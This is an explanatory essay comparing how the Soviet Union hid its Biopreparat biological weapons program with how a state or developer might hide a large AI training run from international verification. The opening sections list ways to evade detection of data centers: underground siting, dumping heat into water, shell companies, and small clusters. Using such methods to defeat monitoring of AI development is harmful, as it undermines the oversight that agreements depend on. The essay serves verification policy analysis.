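# Hiding a biological weapons program and hiding a large AI training run

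## What it means to hide a weapons program or a training run

Biopreparat, an agency the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974, developed and produced biological weapons behind a front of civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology work. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites at its height; other accounts put the staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Western governments were suspicious of Soviet biological work but did not grasp its extent until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

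Large AI data centers, where companies train and run AI models, have so far been much easier to find. Researchers with no access to classified material locate them using commercial satellite pictures, building permits and press reports. *Data centers*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers 96 sites and estimates their power, computing capacity and cost. The institute thinks these sites held about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. At least one commercial firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a similar satellite-based analysis to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

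The contrast matters because some researchers and officials want international limits on AI development, and a limit does little good if a state can break it for fifteen years without anyone noticing.

### Existence, purpose and current use

An outside observer may want to know whether a facility exists, what it is for, or what the people in it are doing now. An observer who answers one of these questions may still not know the answers to the others.

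Biopreparat's institutes had a civilian cover, meaning a real or pretended peaceful purpose that explained what a passer-by or a satellite could see. Some of their work was in fact civilian, though by Davis's account civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. An analyst with a good photograph of such a plant could still be wrong about its purpose, because the equipment is dual-use, and a vaccine maker and a weapons maker need the same tanks and skills. Iraq finished its anthrax and botulinum toxin factory at Al-Hakam quickly by taking equipment from nominally civilian facilities, including vaccine producers. The Soviet Union also built some plants to make civilian products in peacetime and switch to weapons agents in an emergency, so even an observer who knew what such a plant was for would not have known what it was making at the time.

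Outsiders can usually confirm that an AI data center exists and often get a fair idea of its purpose, but they have trouble learning more. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska data center draws 237 megawatts for its computers and cost $9.0 billion. The entry also lists four likely types of Google chip and gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Companies use sites like this to run experiments, train new models and serve existing models to customers, and nobody can tell from the cooling equipment on the outside which of these is happening.

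*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that states were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's older system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, where inspectors measured material, checked layouts and installed surveillance. Inspectors therefore knew a good deal about how those facilities were being used, but the system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities elsewhere in the country.

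What a monitor needs to know depends on what the rule prohibits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two violations that an AI agreement might have to catch: unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. A data center might be unauthorized because it exceeds a permitted size or because its owner never reported it. To catch this, a monitor mostly needs to know that the site exists and how big it is. An unauthorized training run could take place inside a known data center, so even a perfect map of the world's data centers would not be enough to catch it. The monitor would need to know what the data centers are currently being used for.

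### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

Biopreparat violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The convention prohibits its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also prohibits weapons and equipment for delivering them. No microbe is illegal as such. A flask of anthrax is lawful in a vaccine laboratory but not in a weapons program, because its legality depends on what the owner intends to do with it and whether the amount fits the stated reason.

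The convention has no inspectors. A British draft had included verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both. The final text left members a right to complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation of itself. Experts studied possible verification measures from 1991, and governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events (2026). CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) reported that the group was still meeting in Geneva in August 2026, with progress on some issues and little time left.

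Between 1975 and 1989, no foreign official had the right to enter a Soviet institute and ask what it was making. Even with that right, an inspector would have had to infer the institute's purpose from equipment that could be used for either weapons or civilian work.

### What a training run consumes

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's parameters from data. The parameters are the numbers that determine the model's behavior, and they are stored in a file. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, the electricity to run and cool them, a very large body of text or other data, and staff who can design the run and keep it going.

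Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement could use the same unit to set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which its rules apply.

Chips differ in speed, so a count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts every site into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same performance. It divides the combined theoretical peak rate of a site's chips, using the 8-bit arithmetic common in frontier training, by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

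IT power is the electricity that goes to a data center's computers, while facility power is all the electricity the data center draws, including for cooling. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information about a site. The 96 sites in the database have a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

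These units can be used to estimate how quickly a known site could complete a run. Google Omaha has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a peak of about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about seven hours. No real run reaches the peak, but assuming one reached a third of it, the run would take about 21 hours. A single large data center could therefore repeat a frontier run of 2024 in a day, and weekly satellite pictures taken before and after would look the same. Frontier runs have grown since then, so this estimate applies to the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, not to today's best models.

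### Four channels

Observers can discover a hidden weapons program or training run through its buildings and energy use, its supplies, its people, or on-site inspection. In each case, they look for a signature, which is a trace that the activity leaves behind.

A state can monitor another's buildings and energy use without permission, using its own satellites and other remote collection, which arms control specialists call national technical means. Wasil and colleagues think infrared imaging is especially promising for AI, because chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. They also list countermeasures, including putting the data center underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, and placing the site inside a power plant so that its power use does not stand out. Biopreparat could leave its buildings in plain view without such elaborate measures, because a building that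 makes pathogens looks much like one that makes medicines.

The supply channel differs most between the two cases. Customs records and large payments can point to a buyer of advanced AI chips. A monitor who knows how many chips the factories made can also compare that number with the number in known data centers, and a large gap would suggest a hidden site. A cheating state could try to evade this material accounting by using shell companies, older chips or chips it made itself. Material accounting is much less useful in biology, where a small seed culture can grow into tons of agent. According to Davis, the Soviet Union kept stocks of seed cultures for that purpose and had capacity for hundreds of tons of agent at each of at least nine sites.

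On-site inspection can show what a facility is currently used for, but the suspected state has to consent to it. British and American specialists first entered Biopreparat facilities in January 1991, about seventeen years after the agency's founding and more than a year after Pasechnik told his debriefers about it. For data centers, even consent may not be enough, since a rack of computers looks the same whatever it computes. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

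The remaining source is people, who can report a program's existence, purpose and current use together. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, outsiders learned the full magnitude of the Soviet program when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. But insiders know only what their clearance allows. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, even Biopreparat's managers had no access to the high-level decisions about the program, and the scientists he interviewed could only guess how the military meant to use the weapons. An AI developer that wanted to prevent insiders from revealing a training run would limit how many people knew about it, but could not go below the number needed to do the work.

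### Two readings

On one reading, a large AI project would be much easier to detect than Biopreparat was, because its inputs are big, expensive and scarce. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities, and companies build the largest on empty land in under two years. The Soviet program had no comparable bottleneck. Davis puts the cost of creating and running Biopreparat at 1.5 billion rubles or more over its first fifteen years, a modest sum compared with nuclear weapons research. Baker argues more cautiously that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on chip-intensive training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. Those preparations are substantial. They require ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and an initial verification system that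 governments could expand quickly. His claim also covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips.

The other reading starts from that restriction. Chips and data centers are almost the only notable physical trace of AI development. A biological weapons program has test ranges, animals, munitions and accidents; the Soviet one released anthrax over Sverdlovsk in 1979. A nuclear program eventually conducts a test that sensors around the world can detect. If an AI developer can disguise its computers or use only a few, there may be nothing else to see, and much AI research needs only a few. Again assuming one third of peak performance, 1,000 H100-equivalents would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under six months. At Google Omaha's ratio of power to performance, they would draw about 1.2 megawatts of IT power, half a percent of what that site uses. Medium-sized sites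 also make detection harder. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that a standard Amazon building with no obvious fans outside can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Both readings can be correct, because one is about whether very large sites exist and the other is about small projects and how known sites are used. How much weight each deserves depends on how much computing a dangerous project would need, and that amount is falling as algorithms improve.

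The evidence for the two sides also differs greatly in kind. The Soviet government hid Biopreparat from everyone because the work was about to become illegal and then was illegal. Zilinskas writes that the biological program was therefore classified even more highly than the nuclear one. Its documents remain classified, and historians depend on interviews and memoirs from former employees of the civilian side. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that even the 900-page standard history warns of "large gaps in our understanding". The literature also has a selection problem, because it can't include a biological program that nobody exposed.

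Large training runs are legal almost everywhere, and their owners often publicize them. Epoch AI found many of the sites it tracks through company announcements and news stories. It first learned of a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, and one developer's annual impact report gave the power capacity and chip numbers for a site in Texas. Its results show how well outsiders can find builders who mostly aren't trying to hide. Outsiders could have much more trouble finding a site built by a government that announced nothing, published no permits and chose its buildings to avoid detection by satellite. AI companies' secrecy is mostly commercial. They often don't disclose which developer rents computing at a site or how much, and Epoch AI may be unable to determine this even after analyzing the site thoroughly.

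## How Biopreparat was hidden inside civilian industry

The Soviet government was disguising weapons capacity as civilian industry long before it created Biopreparat. In the 1950s, under Nikita Khrushchev, it began building microbiological factories that could switch to producing military agents if war came. Construction of the first large one, the Berdsk Chemical Factory near Novosibirsk, started in 1957. A decree of August 1958 ordered a second at Omutninsk, about 150 kilometers from Kirov, where the army had its leading biological weapons institute. That month the government also set up a research bureau under the Defense Ministry. The bureau's staff worked on technology for such dual-use plants and kept their military sections ready to start.

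A mobilization plant of this kind normally made civilian products for civilian customers while its military section stood idle. The managers had little to fake, because the freight and payroll really were those of a microbiological factory. They also did not need to keep finished weapons on site, where a visitor might find them. The plants were legal when the government built them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of bacteria in war, but no treaty yet forbade factories that could grow them. The closest equivalent in computing would be a data center that serves ordinary customers until its owner orders a secret training run.

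Some other Soviet biological weapons facilities were less well disguised. According to the *Introduction* to Rimmington's history of Biopreparat (2021), Khrushchev launched a program in August 1958 to develop weapons against crops and livestock, with six institutes under a secret department of the Agriculture Ministry. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes an agricultural weapons institute founded that year at Gvardeyskiy. It belonged to the ministry on paper, but its director usually held a high military rank. It also lay inside a military settlement, behind three security posts, so anyone who got near it could see that the army was involved.

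### The order of April 1974

Sources give different dates for Biopreparat's creation, probably because the decision passed through several stages. Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the agency's creation. Bozheyeva and colleagues cite a 1973 decree from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. The Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry (Glavmikrobioprom), the civilian body that would own Biopreparat on paper, issued the formal order on April 24, 1974. Two months later the new agency took over the Berdsk and Omutninsk factories. Most of the key staff of the Defense Ministry's research bureau transferred to it, and its first head was a major general in the reserves.

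Biopreparat therefore started with working civilian factories and people who already knew how to run their hidden sections. The cover these factories offered was also one reason the Soviet Union decided to build a new biological weapons program. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the country's large existing industry for pharmaceuticals, dietary supplements and microbial protein, and the high probability that the program would stay secret. The industry could supply what Soviet officials called a "legend", a cover story with enough truth in it to withstand questioning.

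A second edict, also from 1974, ordered the faster development of biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry. It had a real civilian purpose as well as providing cover. Soviet genetics was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed the study of Mendelian inheritance. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up, and he argued for the new techniques on military grounds. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs but would give full support to one weapon, though Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine. But several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted political power and money for the scientists he favored. If they were right, one of the program's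 founders promoted weapons to get funding for biology, which the army was using to hide the weapons work.

### Who gave the orders

Glavmikrobioprom owned Biopreparat in name only. The Defense Ministry paid for Biopreparat, and a lieutenant general ran it, according to Bozheyeva and colleagues. A secret council created in 1972 set its scientific program. The council included representatives of the military, the Academy of Sciences, and the health and agriculture ministries. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Aleksey Kosygin, the head of government, approved its members.

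The Defense Ministry's Fifteenth Directorate supervised Biopreparat day to day and also ran the army's own biological institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. It coordinated the two networks, which shared some staff and technology. Even the directorate had a cover name, Post Office Box A-1968. General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor and former health minister, commanded it until 1985.

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) coordinated all Soviet industrial production for military purposes and set Biopreparat's work plans. Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until he left for the United States in 1992. According to his book *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the commission's last five-year plan for Biopreparat listed nearly 300 projects. A separate directorate tracked them until the results were ready for the Defense Ministry,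 which the staff called "the Customer". Zilinskas and Leitenberg conclude that the program could not have existed without the commission's support, although the commission had probably played no part in the original decision.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, was responsible for keeping the program secret. It had its own commander and guards at Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters, which was on a small side street in a mansion that had belonged to a vodka merchant. Once a car with American diplomatic plates stopped outside, and several people got out to look at the fence. They drove away after a few moments, but the staff talked about it for days.

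### Different stories for different people

Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, describes Biopreparat's layers of cover stories, or legends, drawing partly on interviews with former Biopreparat scientists. To the general public, Biopreparat was a pharmaceutical organization. If an outsider learned that one of its institutes was working with a dangerous virus, the explanation was vaccine development. A regional official who became curious about the local institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret.

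The defensive story was especially useful because it explained the secrecy. Guards and sealed files would look odd at an ordinary drug manufacturer, but not at a laboratory that protects the country from germ attack. The story also fitted the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective work, and a real defensive program supported it. Under the code name Problem 5, the Health Ministry's anti-plague institutes studied highly dangerous diseases and prepared defenses against them. The offensive program against humans was code-named Ferment. Ferment scientists at Biopreparat knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover, but the Problem 5 scientists, except possibly some institute directors, did not know about Ferment.

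Anti-plague researchers who collected microbes in the field had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry. Military analysts followed all of the anti-plague institutes' research and requested whatever interested them through the Health Ministry. A scientist could therefore spend a career on public health and supply a weapons program without anyone having to lie to them about it.

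One collaboration, from 1983 to 1990, split the work among three institutes. The anti-plague institute in Volgograd provided the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, animal diseases that people can also catch. A Biopreparat institute at Lyubuchany, near Moscow, studied immune responses to the bacteria. Biopreparat's institute of applied microbiology at Obolensk, also in the Moscow region, did the weapons work. Taken alone, the tasks at Volgograd and Lyubuchany could pass for ordinary medical research.

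The Volgograd institute still had features that its official purpose did not explain well. Unlike other anti-plague institutes, it had no natural outbreaks to study or field stations to run. Its large collection covered two diseases that rarely appeared in the Soviet Union. A specialist might have wondered why, but only after learning what the collection contained.

According to Zilinskas, most scientists, engineers and technicians in the offensive program didn't know the overall plan, and so didn't know the final purpose of their own work. Full access required a special "F" clearance, which few people held in the early years. Staff in the secret laboratories needed some explanation, so KGB officers told them at compulsory briefings that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. President Nixon had in fact ended the American offensive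 program in 1969. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but few could check what they were told. According to FAS, the United States had itself encouraged this belief in the late 1960s, with a covert deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret program.

Alibek's account shows how the system affected a senior manager. He was an army colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two versions of his internal passport, one of which identified him as a civilian employee. He had instructions to watch what he said in front of lower-ranking staff, including his driver. In 1988 he met three officers from the General Staff unit responsible for loading biological agents onto bombers and missiles. They were the first people from that unit he had met in about thirteen years in the program. They did not tell him which cities were on their target list, and he did not ask.

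Knowledge of the program was just as restricted within the military. Between 1990 and 1993, a group of American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts about Cold War strategy. Zilinskas found neither "biology" nor "biological" in the two resulting volumes. He thinks it highly likely that even in the General Staff, only a few people knew about the program around 1970. The absence of these words is suggestive evidence at best, because the interviewees may have known about the program and chosen not to mention it, or nobody may have asked.

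### How large it was

Rimmington estimates that Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 staff, while Davis puts the number at 50,000 or more. Estimates for the whole Soviet program, including the army's institutes and the other ministries, go up to about 65,000. FAS gives a much lower figure for the whole program of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and research sites, which is mostly below Rimmington's range for Biopreparat alone.

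Much of this disagreement is probably about whom to count. A technician who made antibiotics at Berdsk and knew nothing of weapons worked for Biopreparat, but a historian could reasonably not count that person as part of the weapons program. The weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had about 800 employees in 1991, and forty sites of that size would have employed 32,000 people. Nobody knows whether Stepnogorsk was typical, so this rough check shows only that Rimmington's range is plausible.

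The sources agree better on the number of facilities. By 1988 Biopreparat had about 40 in 15 cities, though Davis counts 52 sites. Far fewer were central to the weapons work, and these were scattered among others where much less was secret. Rimmington lists five major military-focused research institutes and five dual-use production plants, along with design offices and pilot facilities.

### Stepnogorsk

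Construction at Stepnogorsk began in 1982, 14 kilometers outside a closed industrial town. The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk had killed some 70 people, and the government needed another site to continue the army's anthrax work. From 1984 to 1987 it moved core specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk. Alibek was the director from the end of 1983, and his deputy came from the army's institute in Kirov.

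The planners put the new plant next to an existing civilian one. Progress, a commercial biotechnology factory, supplied the site with electricity and heat, and its former deputy director managed the construction. An outsider who looked at the power lines, steam pipes or hiring of microbiologists would therefore have found a civilian factory that needed all three anyway. The hidden plant was officially called the Scientific Experimental and Production Base, but it went by a post office box number, 2076. The two sites were so closely connected that Zilinskas lists the weapons plant under the name Progress.

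The plant had some civilian output of its own. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that it developed vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines and made them in experimental quantities. It also developed an improved process for making ethanol, which Progress then used. In 1989 the Soviet authorities decided to convert some of its production lines to human insulin and other civilian preparations, but the Soviet Union broke up before they could carry out the plan.

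Stepnogorsk was intended mainly for wartime use. It was one of six mothballed Biopreparat plants meant for large-scale production during what planners called the "special time", meaning mobilization for total war. (Rimmington counts five dual-use production plants.) Western experts estimated that, once mobilized, the plant could have produced 300 metric tons of anthrax agent in ten months. This figure describes capacity rather than a stockpile, because full-scale production never took place. Development work did go on there from 1984 to 1990.

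Several features of the site are hard to explain as civilian. It had a row of bunkers with reinforced concrete walls two meters thick, reportedly strong enough to survive a nuclear attack. Soil and grass covered the bunkers, so they looked like small hills. A railway spur with loading equipment served the storage bunkers, and a helicopter landing site was nearby. One laboratory building contained a steel chamber for testing munitions, which no maker of vaccines or herbicides needs. Some of the specialists held military rank.

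An observer would have had trouble using most of these clues. The test chamber was indoors, an officer in civilian clothes looks like anyone else, and a railway spur is normal at a factory. The bunkers were the best evidence visible from outside, but they pointed to a military interest in the site more than to anthrax, since a government that expected nuclear war had other reasons to build underground.

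According to Eurasianet's *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk*, the factory officially made fertilizer, but a regional historian who grew up in the town had always found the tight security suspicious. She and many other residents suspected that the plant made biological weapons, though they learned more only when Americans became involved after independence. They reported these memories long afterward, and it's easy to remember having been suspicious once the answer is known. Still, it seems that the neighbors doubted the cover story but couldn't prove it was false.

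The plant's economics didn't fit those of a drug maker well either. After 1991 the government of Kazakhstan tried to turn it into a pharmaceutical business, but heat, power and maintenance cost so much that its products were too expensive to sell. American specialists who studied the site in 1997 concluded that the buildings did not meet international quality standards for making pharmaceuticals, though they could have been used for ethanol or biological insecticides. A plant designed to make money from medicines would presumably have been built differently. But many Soviet factories turned out to be uncompetitive, so poor economics would not have distinguished this one from a real drug maker at the time.

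### Real medicines

Biopreparat's civilian work was much larger than the samples from Stepnogorsk suggest. By the late 1980s it controlled the domestic production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and according to FAS, it accounted for most Soviet biotechnological production. Patients took its drugs, whereas the managers of a shell would have had to invent customers and deliveries, and the Health Ministry would have noticed that the medicines never arrived.

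This output gave the agency ordinary reasons for nearly everything it did. A large vaccine maker needs production tanks, animal houses and laboratories that can contain dangerous microbes. It recruits the best young microbiologists, as Stepnogorsk did from Russian institutes, and it has reason to import foreign equipment and discuss technology with foreign firms. In the late 1980s Alibek was one of Biopreparat's main contacts with Western pharmaceutical companies, and for *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Rimmington interviewed British bioscience companies that had dealt with the agency. Foreign partners did not have to be naive to deal with Biopreparat, because it really did produce medicines.

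Vaccine development was a believable legend for the same reason. The army's institute in Kirov, which led Soviet biological weapons research from the 1950s, had earlier developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock. According to Zilinskas, Soviet veterinarians gave it to 140 million animals in 1960, when anthrax killed 3,500 domestic animals, down from 30,500 in 1947. By the time Biopreparat opened, Soviet research on preventing anthrax had been producing good results for decades.

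How much of Biopreparat's work was peaceful is still in dispute. Davis puts the peaceful share at no more than roughly 15 percent at any site, while FAS reports that the staff was split more or less evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". Antidotes can be part of a defense program or protect an attacker's own troops, so the FAS estimate doesn't necessarily mean that half the work was civilian, but the two estimates are still far apart. The exact share may not matter much for concealment, because the civilian part only had to be large enough to justify what outsiders could see.

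### How much of this is certain

Historians rely on a small number of former Biopreparat employees. For their standard history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other sources. According to FAS, they learned far more from such interviews than from declassified records. Disclosing information about the old program is a crime in Russia. Scientists in the other former Soviet republics talk more freely, but they knew less.

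Such witnesses can describe their own institutes well, but much of what they report about the top of the system is secondhand. For example, the story that Ovchinnikov launched the program with a memorandum to the Central Committee comes from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, who never read the memorandum. Friends at the Academy of Sciences told him roughly what was in it.

Smaller details conflict too. Bozheyeva and colleagues write that Alibek directed a research team at Stepnogorsk that produced a new anthrax agent in 1988, but by his own account he had moved to Moscow in 1987. His memoir also describes a high-level decision to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with disease agents. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such delivery system was ever completed or tested. Both can be true, since officials may have ordered a weapon that engineers never finished, but someone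 who read only the memoir could easily conclude that the missiles were ready.

The classified documents could settle some of these questions. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, looked in the Russian archives for a top-secret decree of August 1967 on preparations for chemical and biological warfare. He found only a reference to it in the index of the closed Central Committee files. But Rimmington was able to use official documents about Biopreparat from the Russian state archives, as well as business correspondence and recent Russian memoirs. Because Biopreparat officially belonged to a civilian industry, it left civilian records, which seem to be easier to obtain than anything held by the Defense Ministry.

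The army's share of the program remains the least known. Zilinskas considers it the larger and more important part, and wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Defense Ministry had spoken truthfully about it. The army's institutes had no commercial business like Biopreparat's. They relied mostly on military secrecy and have kept their secrets better over time. Biopreparat's cover required contact with the outside world, and Pasechnik defected during a visit to France.

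## What Western intelligence saw and what it missed

American analysts were looking for a Soviet biological weapons program decades before Pasechnik's trip to France. By 1980 they had photographs of several of its most important sites, but they could rarely tell from a photograph what a site was for.

### An island in the Aral Sea

The site Western analysts had suspected longest was Vozrozhdeniya Island, in a barren part of Soviet Central Asia. In a 1951 report compiled from wartime files, a former German intelligence officer named Hirsch stated that the Soviet Union had moved its biological field trials to the island in 1936. *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a secret article by Lexow and Hoptman that the CIA later released, describes the search that followed. Analysts read whatever they could find on the region's fishing, weather and geology. They learned almost nothing about the island, but this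 proved little because they learned almost nothing about the neighboring islands either.

The first photographs of the island came in 1957, almost certainly from a U-2 spy plane, since no reconnaissance satellite had flown yet. They showed more than 150 buildings in two groups, with barracks for about 1,400 people. A high wall surrounded the southern group, and tracks led from it to five spots, each with a tower and one or two small buildings. The photo interpreters thought of germ weapons at once, because the island had been on the suspect list for years. They then considered and rejected other explanations, including a missile station, a prison, a fish-processing plant and a school for secret police, but were certain only that the site was military.

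Three details kept them from calling it a biological test range. The grids for measuring how an agent spreads looked small and ill-defined compared with those at American and Soviet proving grounds. The island had no sophisticated airstrip and no place to decontaminate aircraft. About 35 buildings, presumably inhabited, stood on a smaller island to the south, where the prevailing wind would have carried anything released. A second set of pictures in 1959 did not settle the question. Lexow and Hoptman concluded that there was "no firm evidence" of an offensive Soviet program, because an advanced one should have come to light since the war, as the nuclear and chemical programs had.

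The original suspicion was correct. Zilinskas lists the island as the Defense Ministry's field test site. The analysts' doubts depended on assumptions about how a country would test such weapons, many of them taken from American practice. Almost thirty years after the first photographs, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) still called the island only a "candidate" test site.

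### Suspect factories

Satellite photographs later pointed to sites on the mainland too. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980), a *Boston Globe* story that relied on unnamed officials, reported that American intelligence saw signs of expansion at Soviet production facilities in 1975, the year the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The facilities, at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk, should have been being dismantled. Most of the evidence came from satellite photographs, and officials did not consider it conclusive. They decided not to raise the matter with Moscow, partly to protect détente.

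By 1980 the agencies still suspected Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, which had army institutes, but had ruled out Omutninsk, where Biopreparat had taken over a civilian factory with a hidden military section in 1974. Of the three sites, they had dropped only the one with a civilian cover. A single newspaper story is thin evidence for a pattern, though. The officials may have meant only that Omutninsk was not producing any agent at the time, which could well have been true of a plant held in reserve for wartime.

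Analysts understood in general terms why a Soviet program would be hard to detect. In the CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), several agencies assessed a Soviet effort to make new biological and chemical warfare (BCW) agents through genetic engineering. They wrote that the effort would not necessarily need "unique and identifiable production facilities or storage sites", and that large-scale production could probably begin within days to weeks. They expected that even on-site inspections would not be enough to catch a violation in time. Establishing intent would be critical, because the Soviets could easily explain small quantities of an agent.

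A year later the agencies came close to describing Biopreparat's wartime plan. According to the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), secret research institutes across the country would keep small "seed" cultures and, when needed, ship them to specially equipped plants of the Microbiological Industry that normally made civilian products. The report qualifies this with "reportedly", and government censors blacked out the sources and most of the text before release. Outside readers therefore can't know whether the agencies had a list of plants or only a description of the scheme.

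In a 1986 booklet for the public, the Defense Intelligence Agency placed the weapons plants under the Defense Ministry and did not mention Biopreparat. It described the microbiological industry as a source of vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines for legitimate use. The agency may have been protecting its sources, or its analysts may not have believed the report about civilian plants.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

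The strongest evidence before 1989 came from an accident in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals that foreigners could not then visit. Compound 19, a military base on the southern side of the city, contained an institute that worked on anthrax. The institute belonged to the Defense Ministry, and Zilinskas lists it separately from Biopreparat's facilities, though some accounts assign it to Biopreparat.

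A cloud of anthrax spores escaped from the institute in 1979, on April 2 or 3 according to most sources. Alibek, who heard the story from colleagues, gave the date as March 30, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a guide to declassified documents, reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a critical filter in a vent. Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn, in the standard history, similarly blame a defect in the exhaust system of a spray dryer, a machine that turns liquid culture into powder.

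The wind carried the spores south over a residential and industrial district. A ceramics factory with about 2,200 workers was hit hardest because its ventilation system drew in outside air. At least 18 of its workers died in the following weeks. Medical teams gave antibiotics to affected households, crews hosed down buildings with chlorine solution, and the authorities vaccinated about 47,000 people.

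Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on meat from infected animals. This was a good cover story because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. Other explanations circulated in the city, including a gas explosion said to have killed 100 people. Boris Yeltsin, then the regional Communist Party chief, later said the official finding he received was that a dog had carried the disease.

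The West heard nothing until October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report about a germ accident. In its first assessment that month, the CIA treated an accident at a weapons institute as one of several possibilities. As more details emerged in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister had visited the city. Satellites had photographed the emergency as it happened, but apparently nobody recognized it until the émigrés' reports prompted analysts to look.

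In March 1980 an interagency group concluded in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak, which killed dozens of people. The group judged that the number of victims pointed to more agent than any peaceful purpose could explain, and found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological warfare program. The State Department accepted that weapons stocks were involved but saw inadequate evidence of current production.

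The Carter administration considered asking the Soviets to admit scientists from neutral countries. According to Beecher, some officials worried that the Soviets would clear out the evidence first and leave the United States looking silly. The CIA was studying whether the Soviets could clean the plant quickly without outsiders noticing.

### The dispute among Western experts

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which analysts thought was too long for a single cloud of spores to explain. They therefore assumed that some victims had inhaled anthrax and others had later eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud. But the intelligence reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and Meselson took this as a reason to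 doubt the sources, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April also told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual.

Meselson had another reason for caution. The same intelligence agencies were the source of the Reagan administration's charge that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found that charge unsubstantiated.

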